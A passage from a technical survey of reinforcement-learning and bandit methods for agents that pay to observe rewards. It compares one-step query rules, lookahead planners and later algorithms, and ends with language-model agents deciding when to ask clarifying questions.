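The value-based rules did better in the long-Y, as expected, because they didn't query unavoidable rewards. A rule that queries everything 25 times spends 250 units on each unavoidable state at the higher price and learns nothing useful. The simulation-based rules did better in the chain and the grid. In the grid, the value-based rules collected more reward but made so many more queries that their total after query costs was lower. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a smaller k might have helped, which fits the formula's tendency to overspend.

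Never querying did remarkably well in the chain at the higher price. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic beliefs. Learning was also expensive for the number of episodes available. Querying just ten actions 25 times each would cost 2,500 units, or about 0.6 per episode.

These experiments don't isolate the problem of rewards that are useful only together, but a calculation with the same kind of beliefs shows how serious it can be. Suppose one route has a known total, the other has ten unknown rewards, and the known route is ahead by 3. Learning one of the ten exactly is worth about 0.0004 per episode, while learning all ten is worth about 0.29, roughly 76 times the sum of the ten separate values.

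At a price of 10 per query, the greedy formula with k = 1 gives 0.16 of a query for each reward over 4,096 episodes, so the agent buys nothing. But if it took the unknown route once and queried all ten rewards, it would pay 100 units, lose 3 units of expected reward and gain about 381 units afterwards, a figure that already accounts for noise.

Krueger and colleagues warn against treating their results as a rigorous evaluation. They estimated the value of a reward from a single imagined environment at a time, though they found that using more could improve performance significantly. In the two-reward example, a single draw would give a reward an omniscient value of zero three times in four. They say this is why the value-based rules queried too little in early episodes.

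### Scoring rewards by uncertainty or information

More recent work often gives each reward a score that can be positive even when seeing only that reward wouldn't change the agent's choice. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) considers an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded steps. The agent can have a limited number of steps labelled with rewards, and it predicts the other rewards from those labels.

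Their method multiplies the agent's uncertainty about a step's reward by how readily the step leads, over many further steps, to places that currently look valuable. The score covers only the next label, but it measures the reduction in uncertainty rather than the improvement in the decision. In the two-reward example, either query removes half of the variance in the unknown route's total, so an uncertainty score for the first query would not be zero.

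The method needed both quantities to keep labelling low. In the larger of two mazes, it reached 95% of the return available with full labelling after labelling 0.15% of the states. Using uncertainty alone took 2.79%, and using only the connection to valuable places took 2.51%. A rule that labelled states one step before the most promising one took 3.28%, slightly more than the 2.88% needed when choosing at random.

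The drawback is that uncertainty about unavoidable rewards also counts. Zhang and colleagues derive their method from an ideal rule that weights each reward by how often the best policy collects it. In a Late Fork with four corridor steps and no discounting, that rule would put four fifths of its weight on the corridor rewards, although they can't affect the choice. The method also uses a fixed number of labels and doesn't compare a label's value with its price.

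*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) solves the problem of unavoidable rewards. Its method chooses the query that reveals the most about the difference between two candidate policies' returns. Unavoidable rewards cancel out of that difference, so querying them scores zero. In the two-reward example, the first query gives 0.5 bits of information about the difference and the second gives the remaining 1 bit, so the agent has a reason to make the first query.

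The agent can't decide when to stop from the number of bits alone, though. If the first reward is 0, the second still provides 1 bit about the difference, even though the unknown route is already known to be worse. The agent has to drop that route from its candidates or it will pay for a useless observation. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, this approach came second in both mazes at the 95% level, but it did much worse on a simulated running robot, where the returns of different policies were harder to estimate.

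Measuring information also doesn't always solve the problem of observations that are useful only together. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a program takes measurements one at a time before predicting a label. Several measurements are each 0 or 1, and one further measurement, the indicator, shows which of them equals the label. The best plan is to take the indicator first and then the measurement it points to. But the indicator alone gives no information about the label, so a rule that scores each measurement separately never takes it first.

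Independent rewards along a path are an easier case because they add up, so observing any uncertain reward gives some information about the total. An information score can therefore be positive for observing the first of two such rewards, even when that observation has zero decision value. This no longer holds if an observation mainly shows which other reward to observe.

### When adding one label at a time works

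Choosing labels one at a time can work very well when the agent can measure the result of each choice. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, also choose which recorded states to label, but their learner treats every unlabelled reward as zero, or as the lowest possible reward. For each label, their sequential method tries adding each unlabelled state, trains a policy, measures the policy's true return, and keeps the state that helps most.

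In six small environments, the sequential method matched an exhaustive search for the best set of labels. In one that had a dangerous cliff, labelling 10% of the states gave a return of about −96 under both methods, compared with −1,249 for a rule that used no such measurements. At 2,000 trials a minute, choosing 25 states out of 50 exhaustively would take about 120,000 years (Chaudhari and colleagues give a million years, which is too high), while the sequential method needs 950 trials, or about half a minute.

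This is weaker evidence for one-step query rules than it looks. The method measures a label's effect after trying it, while an agent that pays to observe rewards has to decide before it sees them. Several of the environments also had a single goal, so one label can be enough for the agent to succeed. In the two-reward example, even the measured gains would be zero at first. If both unknown rewards are 1 and the agent labels one of them, the unknown route appears to be worth 1, which is still less than the alternative's 1.5.

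One of these environments, two rooms joined by a doorway, also shows how easy it is to misjudge which rewards matter. When half the states had labels, labelling states at random gave a return of 0.72, while labelling the most visited ones gave 0.18. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this difference to the need to label the doorway early, but labelling the doorway changes nothing, because its reward is zero and the learner already assumes zero for anything unlabelled.

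The goal is a more likely explanation. When 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of states were labelled at random, the average return was 0.26, 0.53, 0.72, 0.91 and 0.99. At those shares, the chance of labelling at least one of two particular states is 0.19, 0.51, 0.75, 0.91 and 0.99. We would expect this pattern if labelling either of two squares beside the goal is enough and labelling the frequently visited squares elsewhere adds nothing.

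## When the rule waits too long to query

In a plain bandit with a fixed price, an agent using a one-step rule never queries late, meaning it never declines to pay at one step and then pays at a later one. After it declines, its belief stays the same while the horizon shrinks. Krueger and colleagues give the same reason for why the best plan never resumes querying once it has stopped. Under the next-action rule the comparison never changes, and under the knowledge gradient the same g(1) is multiplied by fewer steps each time.

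Suppose an agent has 100 steps to choose between a Beta(1, 1) arm and an arm with a known mean of 0.5, and the price of a query is 9. Under the knowledge gradient, a query is worth 8.25 at step 1, so the agent declines. By step 50, its value has fallen to 50/12, or about 4.2.

Once the rule declines to query, it will therefore keep declining unless something else changes. The stakes may rise, the agent may move to a different situation, evidence may arrive without a query, the arms may change, or the agent's estimates may contain random error. Any of these can lead to a late query, which is sometimes the right choice.

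### Higher stakes later

Suppose a pilot project comes before a full launch. Rewards have weight 1 in steps 1 to 90 and weight 50 in steps 91 to 100. A known arm gives a reward of 0.5. The other arm has a 0.4 probability of being one that always gives 1, and otherwise it always gives 0. A query costs 1.

One query reveals which kind of arm the unknown arm is. With probability 0.4, it gives 0.5 more reward, so the query raises expected reward by 0.2 on each later pilot step and by 10 on each launch step. The unknown arm's estimated reward is 0.4, so trying it during the pilot gives up 0.1 in expected reward and brings the total cost to 1.1.

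From step 1 to step 89, the next-action rule compares 0.2 with 1.1, so the agent does not query. At step 90, the next action is part of the launch, so the rule compares 10 with 1.1 and the agent queries.

| Step of the query | Gain on later steps | Cost, including lost reward | Net gain over never querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 1.1 | 116.7 |
| 90 | 100 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| 91 | 90 | 6 | 84 |

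An agent that doesn't learn about the higher stakes until they apply would query at step 91, when trying the worse-looking arm gives up 5 units instead of 0.1.

The knowledge gradient counts the gain from every later step, so it compares 117.8 units with the query cost of 1.1 and the agent queries at step 1. Only the next-action rule makes the agent wait. That delay loses 0.2 units on each of 89 steps, or 17.8 in total, but the agent still collects 85% of what it could have gained because most of the possible gain comes at the end. The loss grows with the length of the pilot. With 10,000 pilot steps instead of 90, the next-action rule would still net 98.9 units, while querying at step 1 would net 2,098.7.

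Companies face a similar problem before a new law takes effect. Jiang, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts*, give the example of the EU's data protection regulation, announced in April 2016 and enforced from May 2018. A website could test new designs during those two years, but the most profitable design under the old rules might be a poor choice under the new ones. In their model, the agent experiments for a fixed number of rounds and must then keep one option until the end. It knows in advance how the change will affect the reward from any outcome it observes.

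Observing is free in this model, but testing an option for later use can mean giving up reward now. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm first uses some of the experimental rounds to find the best option under the future rules, then spends the rest on current reward. When both phases are long, the number of testing rounds grows roughly as the 2/3 power of the commitment's length, so a commitment eight times as long needs about four times as much testing. The worst-case regret also grows as the 2/3 power, as it does with paid observations.

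Choosing the reserved share in advance is provably enough to get the best possible worst-case growth rate. A fixed share may still not be best for every company, because a growth rate leaves out constant factors that could matter a lot over two years. But an agent using the next-action rule would do far worse, because it would have no reason to test for the new law until the last experimental round, and one round of noisy results would tell it very little.

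### Free evidence can start the knowledge gradient late

The knowledge gradient can also make an agent query late when it needs two observations and one of them eventually arrives free. Suppose the agent is again choosing between the Beta(1, 2) arm and a known 0.5, with 1,000 steps and a price of 1. A single observation is worth zero, so the agent doesn't query. After step 500, another clinic publishes one result for the unknown treatment.

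With probability 1/3 the published result is a success, which ties the two arms. One more observation is then worth 1/20 on each of the 499 following steps, or about 25 units, so the agent finally queries. With probability 2/3 the result is a failure and the agent never queries. Averaged over both outcomes, the agent nets about 8.0 units from querying. The two-query plan from step 1 nets 15.1 units, even if the agent ignores the published result.

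The agent queried only because of the free result, and only when that result was good. Half the horizon had already passed by then.

Free evidence can also cause the opposite mistake. Suppose that in the pilot and launch example, a free report will soon reveal the unknown arm's reward. A query at step 1 now gains 0.2 per step only until the report arrives, so it needs at least six steps before then to cover its cost of 1.1. The knowledge gradient still values the query at 117.8 units, because it is calculated as if the agent will learn nothing more. An agent using it would pay even if the report were due on the next step. Hay and colleagues proved that a one-step rule never buys when the optimal rule wouldn't, but their proof does not apply here, because an agent that declines to query will still receive new information.

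*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) separates the benefit of waiting for free information from the effect of delay. It compares acting now, choosing now but acting later, and waiting for the information before choosing. If two agents act at the same time, the one that chooses after seeing the information does at least as well as the one that chooses beforehand, so the information never has negative value. Waiting can still be a mistake if the loss from delay exceeds the value of the information.

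### When a late query is right

In a task with several states, the agent may have to travel before it reaches a reward worth querying. Schulze and Evans' Late Fork is the simplest case. With a four-step corridor, the first useful query comes at step five.

Measuring can also affect the next state. For example, a medical test might tire the patient. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) divides the advantage of a measurement into an immediate effect on the current decision, which is never negative, and a delayed effect on the next state, which can be negative. An agent that counts only the immediate effect may measure too soon or too often.

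But an agent can also pass the place where it should have gathered information. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) describes this failure in POMCP, a widely used planner that chooses actions by simulating possible futures. When there is a long gap between gathering information and using it, POMCP tends to ignore the information, even if the best plan depends on it. The planner first evaluates a new branch by simulating random actions, and an agent that acts at random gets no benefit from knowing more, so the estimated value of a detour to gather information reflects only the delay.

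Late queries are also necessary when the arms change over time. *Information versus reward in a changing world* (Navarro and Newell, 2014) studies this with a guessing game in which one of two lights comes on in each of 50 trials. On each trial, a player can either bet on a colour without seeing the result or give up the bet to watch the light. A correct bet earns one point, a wrong bet loses one, and watching scores nothing.

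One comparison used two models that bet once they are at least 75% confident. The first assumes that the lights' bias never changes, so it observes until it reaches 75% and then bets for the rest of the game. The second assumes a 5% chance of a change on every trial. Its confidence falls while it bets, because a change becomes more likely the longer it goes without observing. After 14 unobserved trials, there is a just over 50% chance that the bias has changed at least once. Eventually the model's confidence drops below 75% and it observes again.

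| Actual behaviour of the lights | Score of the model that assumes no change | Score of the model that expects change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias | 29 | 21 |
| Changing bias | −11 | 15 |

Each row's scores come from a single sequence of lights, so they only illustrate the trade-off. Unnecessary checking lost 8 points, while failing to check lost 26. In an experiment with 108 people, players with changing lights observed less than players with fixed lights in the first ten trials, and more in the remaining forty. A rate of change higher than the real one fit people's choices best. Navarro and Newell think this is because overestimating the rate does less harm than underestimating it.

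An agent with a limited number of reward queries also needs to keep checking. The algorithm in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* spreads its queries over the whole horizon. It runs short and long learning periods side by side, and each starts with a batch of queries. After the batch, the agent keeps choosing arms in the same proportions without looking at the rewards. If its querying falls too far behind an even pace, it makes extra queries.

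Change also makes each query less useful, because the information goes out of date. Halving the best achievable worst-case regret takes four times as many queries when the arms are fixed and eight times as many when they drift.

### Late queries in experiments

The value-based rules that Krueger and colleagues tested queried too little in early episodes, when the agent had the most time left to use what it learned, because their estimates contained random error. Each estimate came from a single imagined environment. In the two-reward example, only one draw in four makes querying look worthwhile, so an agent that draws a new environment each episode first queries in the fourth episode on average.

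This delay does little harm, since losing three episodes reduces reward by only about 0.4 units. The same noise can also make the agent query too much. A favourable draw gives a reward an omniscient value of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.125, so with 100 episodes left the query formula allows 50 queries instead of 12.5. That may partly explain why these rules queried so much in total but too little at the start. Averaging ten draws would reduce the chance of seeing no benefit from 75% to less than 6%. Krueger and colleagues also suggest a method based on confidence bounds, but they didn't measure how much reward was lost to the delay.

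Moving queries to the start doesn't always help. *B-Pref* (2021) tested agents that learn their rewards from a teacher who compares pairs of behaviours. Making the same number of queries in every session worked better than changing the number on a preset schedule. One possible reason is that agents behave so poorly early in training that comparing their attempts gives little information about the choices they will face later.

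Some researchers avoid the problem by setting the amount of early observation by hand. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) study an agent that sees its rewards for free but must pay to see which state it has reached. The agent learns separate values for acting with and without a measurement, and the researchers give measuring actions a small initial bonus so that it tries them. In a simple task with random movements, a starting value of 0.005 was too low, so the agent relied on its predictions before they were accurate and needed more steps and more measurements. In a harder task, the researchers raised the starting value to 10, and the agent took about 1,000 episodes to begin measuring less.

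The bonus affects only the early episodes. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, point out that this program always stops measuring eventually, because it updates both versions of an action the same way except that it subtracts the price from the measuring one. Their own method calculates what a measurement is worth for the agent's later choices, but it doesn't use that calculation to decide how much to measure while the agent is still learning how its actions work. Instead, it measures the first 20 times the agent tries each action in each state.

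Krale and colleagues tested the calculation in a task where a blind attempt succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that measures can spot a failed attempt and start again. Measuring is worthwhile at any cost up to 0.16, and a one-step calculation gives the same limit. But every method they tested stopped measuring at some costs where it was still worthwhile. At a cost of 0.10, for example, the best plan earns 0.875 on average and never measuring earns 0.80. Their main method earned 0.86, and an older planner earned 0.81 without measuring. They suggest that small errors in the learned values caused this, because the two plans differ so little in value.

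*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how late questions affect AI agents that work for people. The researchers removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and gave it to the agent at different points in its work. On short tasks that required software tools, agents that learned the missing goal 10% of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks. That fell to 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through, and to 40% when they never learned it.

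In separate sessions, the agents could ask for the information themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of these models, all from late 2025, asks at the best time.

That conclusion combines results from different kinds of task. The steep early loss came from the short tool-using tasks, while the models' own questions came from simulated office work, where learning the goal made no reliable difference at any point. The researchers also write that information arriving after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never getting it, but in their coding tasks, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%.

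## Rules and planners that count later queries, and how they fared

Most of the mistakes so far come from pricing a single query when only several together can change a decision. An agent can instead estimate how many queries it would take to change its choice, and price them all at once. Krueger and colleagues built a rule on this idea, which they call the mind-changing cost heuristic:

query if c × m < α × L

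L is what the agent expects to lose by committing now, compared with knowing every arm's average. It equals the value of perfect information per step times the number of steps left. m is an estimate of how many queries in a row would bring the second-best arm level with the leader. The user sets the constant α, and a smaller α makes the agent less likely to query. A standard bandit algorithm picks which arm to query until the test fails, and then the agent commits.

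For success-or-failure arms, the estimate is:

m = 2 × [(T + 1) × d]², rounded up, and at least 1

T is the number of times the agent has observed the trailing arm, and d is how far that arm's estimate is behind. With several trailing arms, the agent uses the smallest m. The square makes sense because an arm needs a surplus of roughly (T + 1) × d successes to close the gap, and chance surpluses grow only as the square root of the number of observations.

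Both one-step rules valued a query at zero for the Beta(1, 2) arm against the known 0.5, with 1,000 steps and a price of 1. An agent that started from Beta(1, 1) has observed this arm once, so T is 1, and d is 1/6. The formula gives 0.22, which rounds up to m = 1. Perfect information is worth 1/24 per step, so L is 41.7 over 1,000 steps. The agent queries if 41.7α is greater than 1, which is true for any α above 0.024.

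The choice of α matters more at the next decision. After a failure, the belief is Beta(1, 3), m rises to 2 and L falls to 15.6. At α = 1 the agent queries again, while at α = 0.1 it compares 2 with 1.56 and commits. Committing is a mistake here because a plan that queries until it sees a failure or a third success, and then commits, still nets about 1.9 units.

A high α causes the opposite mistake. L is the value of everything the agent could learn, but m is only the number of queries needed for a tie, and it can be far too low. Suppose the known arm yields 0.9, the other arm's belief is Beta(1, 1), and 500 steps remain. The formula gives m = 1, although the unknown arm needs nine successes in a row to take the lead. L is 2.5, so at α = 1 and a price of 1 the agent queries. No plan can recover its query costs, because querying until the first failure or the ninth success takes 2.8 queries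 on average, which cost more than L. KG(\*) avoids this error by calculating the value of each batch size, but it needs more computation.

### The bandit experiments

Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic on success-or-failure arms over 10,000 steps, at query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with a several-step knowledge gradient that approximated the beliefs by normal distributions, and with two rules that ignored the query cost. The simpler rule queried with probability 1/t at step t, or about ten times over the run at either cost. The other queried until DMED, a standard bandit algorithm, had narrowed the choice to one arm.

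The heuristic was never quite the best, but it performed more consistently than its rivals when the price changed. As expected, the rules that ignore the price did badly in some tests.

In a further test with six arms, the best arm succeeded 70% of the time and the next best 50%, and each query cost 2. The heuristic had slightly lower regret than DMED with a preset stopping time. It was also much less sensitive to α than DMED was to the stopping time, which is useful because a real user can't try dozens of settings first. The long horizon probably helped. Committing to the 50% arm would lose about 2,000 units over the run, the cost of 1,000 queries, so a wide range of values for α leads to the same early decisions.

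### A search that simulates an agent that can't learn

A planner could simulate the future instead of using a formula like this one. Schulze and Evans started from BAMCP, a planner published in 2012 for ordinary reinforcement learning. BAMCP draws a possible world from the agent's belief, plays it out to the horizon, and repeats this many thousands of times. It records the results in a tree of actions and observations, then takes the action with the best average return. With unlimited simulations it finds the best plan, so in principle it performs full lookahead.

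In practice, the tree covers only the first few steps. Beyond it, a simple learner chooses the simulated actions. This learner has trained only on rewards the agent really observed and doesn't learn from those in the simulation. Even if one arm has produced a reward on all ten of its simulated pulls, the learner is just as likely to pick the other arm next.

A simulated query therefore costs c and gains almost nothing, so the planner judges querying not worthwhile and the agent doesn't query. Without real rewards to observe, the learner stays untrained and the next simulation is no better. Schulze and Evans call this a vicious circle. The planner looks many steps ahead, but it makes much the same error as a one-step rule, because no agent in its simulated future could benefit from the information.

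Their replacement, BAMCP++, now also trains the learner on the rewards observed within each simulation, so the learner can favour an arm that has just done well. The planner now runs several simulations from the edge of the tree before deciding which branch to extend, because a few unlucky ones could otherwise make it drop the querying branch too early. Both changes make the search slower.

BAMCP can also perform poorly when the agent doesn't have to pay to observe rewards. Schulze and Evans tested it on an ordinary problem in which the agent knows the rewards but has to discover that completing one of two loops is worthwhile. BAMCP did very well when the loops had four steps, but its performance dropped quickly with longer loops, until it did no better than a simple learner that doesn't plan.

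### The two-arm test

Schulze and Evans compared the two planners on two arms with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Each query cost 0.5, each arm had a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, and each planner ran 200,000 simulations per decision.

One query raises the observed arm's estimate from 1/2 to 3/4 if it shows a success, and lowers it to 1/4 if it shows a failure, in which case the agent switches to the other arm, still at 1/2. The best estimate after the query averages 5/8, so the gain is 0.125 on each later step. Under the knowledge gradient rule, the agent queries when (H − 1) × 0.125 exceeds 0.5, which requires a horizon H of at least 6.

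Full lookahead starts querying at the same horizon. Perfect information about both arms is worth about 0.203 per step. At a horizon of 5, a single query only breaks even, and too little of that value remains afterward to justify another.

BAMCP++ needed a much longer horizon. At 15 steps, it still rated not querying as better after 100,000 simulations, although making one query and then committing gains 1.75 units for a price of 0.5. Schulze and Evans explain that most simulated futures contain mistakes, and that a query pays off only if the agent then acts flawlessly. That requirement is too strong, since the agent recovers the price by acting on the result in just four of the 14 remaining steps. But simulated agents that keep trying the wrong arm, or buy more queries than they need, can easily fail to recover what they paid. At a horizon of 50, they need only four steps out of 49, which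 helps to explain why the search does better when more time remains.

The table compares three simple reference points for these two arms. An agent that queries once and then commits chooses the better arm 80% of the time.

| Horizon | Choosing at random | One query, then commit | Always the best arm, minus three queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 19.7 | 22.5 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 38.5 |

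In tests at horizons up to 40, BAMCP's results stayed closer to those in the random column. It almost never queried at a horizon of 30 and rarely did at 50, where the best plan certainly queries in the first few steps. BAMCP++'s results were mostly close to those in the last column above a horizon of 15.

The knowledge gradient again stops after one observation, so it earns the amounts in the middle column. At a horizon of 30, it therefore earns nearly 3 units less than BAMCP++. It still beats BAMCP by almost 5 units, using one multiplication instead of 200,000 simulations per step.

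Five years later, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) returned to these planners in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*. In the supplement, they repeated the two-arm test and found that the mind-changing cost heuristic beat BAMCP++. The heuristic also came close to the three-query line, including at short horizons where BAMCP++ did no better than chance.

They report using α = 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with the published formula. With Beta(0.5, 0.5) beliefs, L is 0.203 × H, so an agent with α = 0.1 would not query below a horizon of 25. Their program presumably estimated the loss differently. To start querying at exactly the right horizon, the agent would need an α between about 0.41 and 0.49. At α = 1, it would query from a horizon of 3, which is too short for a query to recover its cost. Krueger and colleagues found that the heuristic tolerated different values of α over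 10,000 steps, but that tolerance doesn't extend to very short horizons.

### Larger tasks, where a simple rule sometimes won

Schulze and Evans next compared BAMCP++ with a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic and with First-N on tasks with several states. First-N queries each action in each state the first N times the agent takes it. The tasks were 25 random environments with five states and three actions each, and the Late Fork and Early Fork environments, which have routes of different lengths. Each query cost 0.5. An episode in the fork environments gave a reward of at most 1, so the highest possible total was 30 or 50, depending on the number of episodes.

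| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | **60.2** | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork 4, 30 episodes | **28.2** | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late Fork 5, 30 episodes | **27.4** | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Early Fork 4, 30 episodes | **25.9** | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| Early Fork 5, 30 episodes | **23.8** | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Late Fork 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | **46.3** |
| Late Fork 5, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | **45.2** |
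| Early Fork 4, 50 episodes | 41.2 | 40.1 | **43.2** |
| Early Fork 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | **42.9** |

BAMCP++ did best on the random environments and on every fork with 30 episodes. On the random environments, it earned more reward without querying more, so it was choosing better queries. In a small Late Fork with two corridor steps, it queried only at the fork, which is the best plan.

First-N scored highest in every fork with 50 episodes, even though it paid for the useless corridor rewards in Late Fork. With a four-step corridor, each increase of 1 in N wastes 2 units, but 50 episodes give the agent enough time to recover that loss. A longer horizon hurts BAMCP++, because its search tree grows while the number of simulations stays the same. In Early Fork 5 with 50 episodes, which takes 250 decisions, BAMCP++ came last, 10 units behind First-N.

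The tasks also suited First-N. Every reward was either a success or a failure, which limited the noise, and the values of different actions were rarely very close. So a single N, tuned on the random environments, worked almost everywhere. Schulze and Evans point out that a single N would not work well if one reward had a variance of 1 and another 1,000. Estimating both averages equally well would take 1,000 times as many observations of the noisier reward.

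The heuristic came last in seven of the nine rows, even though Schulze and Evans tuned it separately for each task and kept the same settings throughout for BAMCP++ and First-N. They tuned it this way because it queried far too much and did very badly when its settings were also fixed across tasks.

The likely cause is a change they made to the formula. Their version queries if:

c × μ < E × (Q − V)

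E is the number of episodes left, V is the value of the best policy found so far, and Q is an upper limit on what any policy could earn. The constant μ replaces the estimate m. They suggest setting Q to the highest total reward that an episode could yield. If this limit is 1 but the best route earns only 0.8, the difference of 0.2 remains however much the agent learns. At μ = 1 and a price of 0.5, the agent keeps querying until only two episodes remain.

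The rule is now in effect a timer. To make the agent stop after ten of the 50 episodes in this example, the user would have to set μ to 16, and working that out requires knowing the best route's value. The original bandit version avoids this problem because L falls as the agent becomes more certain. The adapted rule's poor results here are therefore weak evidence against the idea of putting a cost on a change of mind.

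### Bandit rules since 2018

More recent work on bandits has mostly looked for rules with guaranteed limits on regret. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an algorithm whose query count grows only logarithmically with the horizon and adapts to how hard the arms are to tell apart. An earlier algorithm for agents with a query budget always used the whole budget.

Tucker and colleagues included the query price in the problem again. They proved that, for a long enough horizon, the lower bound on worst-case regret grows as c^(1/3), where c is the price per query, so an eightfold increase in price doubles the bound. They also proposed three rules.

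Fixed-N queries for a preset total number of steps, whereas First-N counts queries separately for each action. Fixed-N's total comes from a worst-case formula and can be very large. For two arms, 10,000 steps and a price of 1 per query, the paper's settings give about 3,240 queries. If the arms' mean rewards differ by less than 0.32, those queries cost more than an agent would lose by choosing the worse arm at every step.

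Worth-it-Width compares the cost of telling two arms apart with the loss from choosing the wrong one. If the arms differ by Δ, telling them apart takes up to about 8 × log(4H/δ)/Δ² queries, where δ is the accepted chance of error, while choosing wrongly loses H × Δ. The cost of these queries equals the loss at one value of Δ, about 0.21 in the same example, and below this threshold the agent might as well guess. The agent stops querying once it is confident that the true difference is below the threshold or that one arm is better. Like the mind-changing cost heuristic, this rule accounts for the cost of a whole series of queries, but it uses a cautious upper limit instead of a best estimate.

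Delta Max Regret has the form of a one-step rule in which the agent queries if one more observation would lower an upper limit on its remaining regret by more than c. The limit shrinks with every observation, even one that leaves the agent's choice unchanged, so the calculated reduction isn't zero, the result that makes the knowledge gradient stop querying. In the simplest version, the limit per step is proportional to 1/√n after n observations. Each observation then lowers it by less than the one before, so the agent doesn't miss larger reductions by looking only one step ahead.

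In tests with two arms, a price of 1 and horizons from 1,000 to 100,000, neither Delta Max Regret nor the mind-changing cost heuristic was better throughout. The heuristic committed earlier and was much more likely to commit to the wrong arm. This did little harm when the arms were nearly equal or the horizon was short, but Delta Max Regret did better with larger differences and longer horizons. In the supplement's tests, Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width did better than the heuristic at prices up to 1 and worse at higher prices.

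Delta Max Regret can also decide case by case, which matters when each choice comes with different information. Tucker and colleagues tested this on records from Yahoo's front page, where the agent picks an article for each visitor. Even after paying for its observations, Delta Max Regret did about as well as a model trained on all the data at no cost. Fixed-N improved over time but bought more observations than necessary.

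In *The Price of Knowledge*, Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) allow a different price for each arm and let one arm's reward carry information about similar arms. They prove that the agent still loses nothing by making all its queries before committing.

Schur and colleagues' main algorithm, C3-GP, keeps a plausible range for every arm. It keeps querying while some rival could still beat the safest arm by enough, after adjusting for the rival's price. If an expensive arm resembles a cheap one, the agent can query the cheap one and infer the other's value. When they raised the price of the most expensive arms, C3-GP's regret barely changed, while that of Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width rose. C3-GP also did better with equal prices and on data from a power plant.

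These comparisons give C3-GP an advantage. Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width were designed for a single query cost, so Schur and colleagues ran them as if every query cost as much as the most expensive one. Worth-it-Width also can't use similarities between arms. The comparisons leave out the mind-changing cost heuristic and BAMCP++, so they don't show whether C3-GP would beat either method on the problems those methods were designed for.

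### Tasks with several steps since 2018

*VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks to represent the agent's beliefs and combines them with a simulation-based search. On a single graphics processor, this method learned from less experience and in less time than earlier ones, and it made good use of extra simulations. Schulze and Evans showed that the paid-reward problem can be rewritten in the form that such planners solve, so this method could in principle replace BAMCP++.

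*Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) presents a related method, which trains an agent to buy measurements before it makes a prediction and adjusts its choices according to the result of the whole series of purchases. The computation grows in proportion to the number of possible purchases instead of its square. The test problems include measurements like the indicator described earlier, where one-step choices fail. The paper also notes that one-step choices can be optimal when no measurement has this kind of delayed value.

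Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), at the University of Alberta, do not estimate the value of information. In *Beyond Optimism*, they study agents that may have to ask, press a button or find an available expert before they can see a reward, usually at a penalty of 0.2 per step. They describe a vicious cycle much like BAMCP's. An agent that explores according to its estimated values needs observed rewards to correct them, but those estimates lead it away from the penalized actions that would reveal the rewards.

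Their agent instead counts how often it has tried each action in each situation, including the actions that reveal rewards. Whenever the smallest count falls too far behind the logarithm of the time elapsed, the agent goes to that situation and tries that action. It finds its way there using a separate set of learned values that depend only on where actions lead, so missing rewards can't distort them. In tests with 100 runs each, this was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every environment.

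*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* improved on this with a schedule that uses some episodes to observe new rewards and the rest to earn them. The number of observing episodes grows as the logarithm of the total number of episodes. The method beat the 2024 one on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five.

Neither result shows that the agents query economically, because both papers measure how well the agent acts after training, when it has stopped exploring, and leave out the cost of the observations it bought while learning. The 2024 agent keeps buying observations even after it has found the best policy. The schedule in the later paper must be tuned by hand for each environment and ignores the price of observations. That paper describes deciding when to stop observing as an optimal stopping problem that still leaves considerable room for improvement.

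## Language-model agents that decide whether to ask a person

When a person's request is ambiguous, an assistant built on a language model faces a similar choice between acting on its best guess and first asking what the person wants. Asking provides information about which actions the person would reward, but it takes the person's time. In most studies of this choice, the agent asks before it acts and earns one reward at the end, so asking has no opportunity cost, as in the problems that Hay and colleagues studied.

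Some agents score a possible question by its decision value, the expected rise in the final reward. Others use information gain, the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty, measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit if the agent thought both answers were equally likely.

### Asking only if one answer improves the decision

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-step rule based on decision value. A language model assigns a probability to each thing the person might want and writes several candidate questions. For each question, it generates the possible answers and re-estimates the probabilities after each one. The question's decision value is how much more reward, on average, the agent's best action would then bring. If the highest decision value exceeds the price c, the agent asks that question, updates its belief with the real answer and repeats the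 calculation. It acts once no question's decision value exceeds c.

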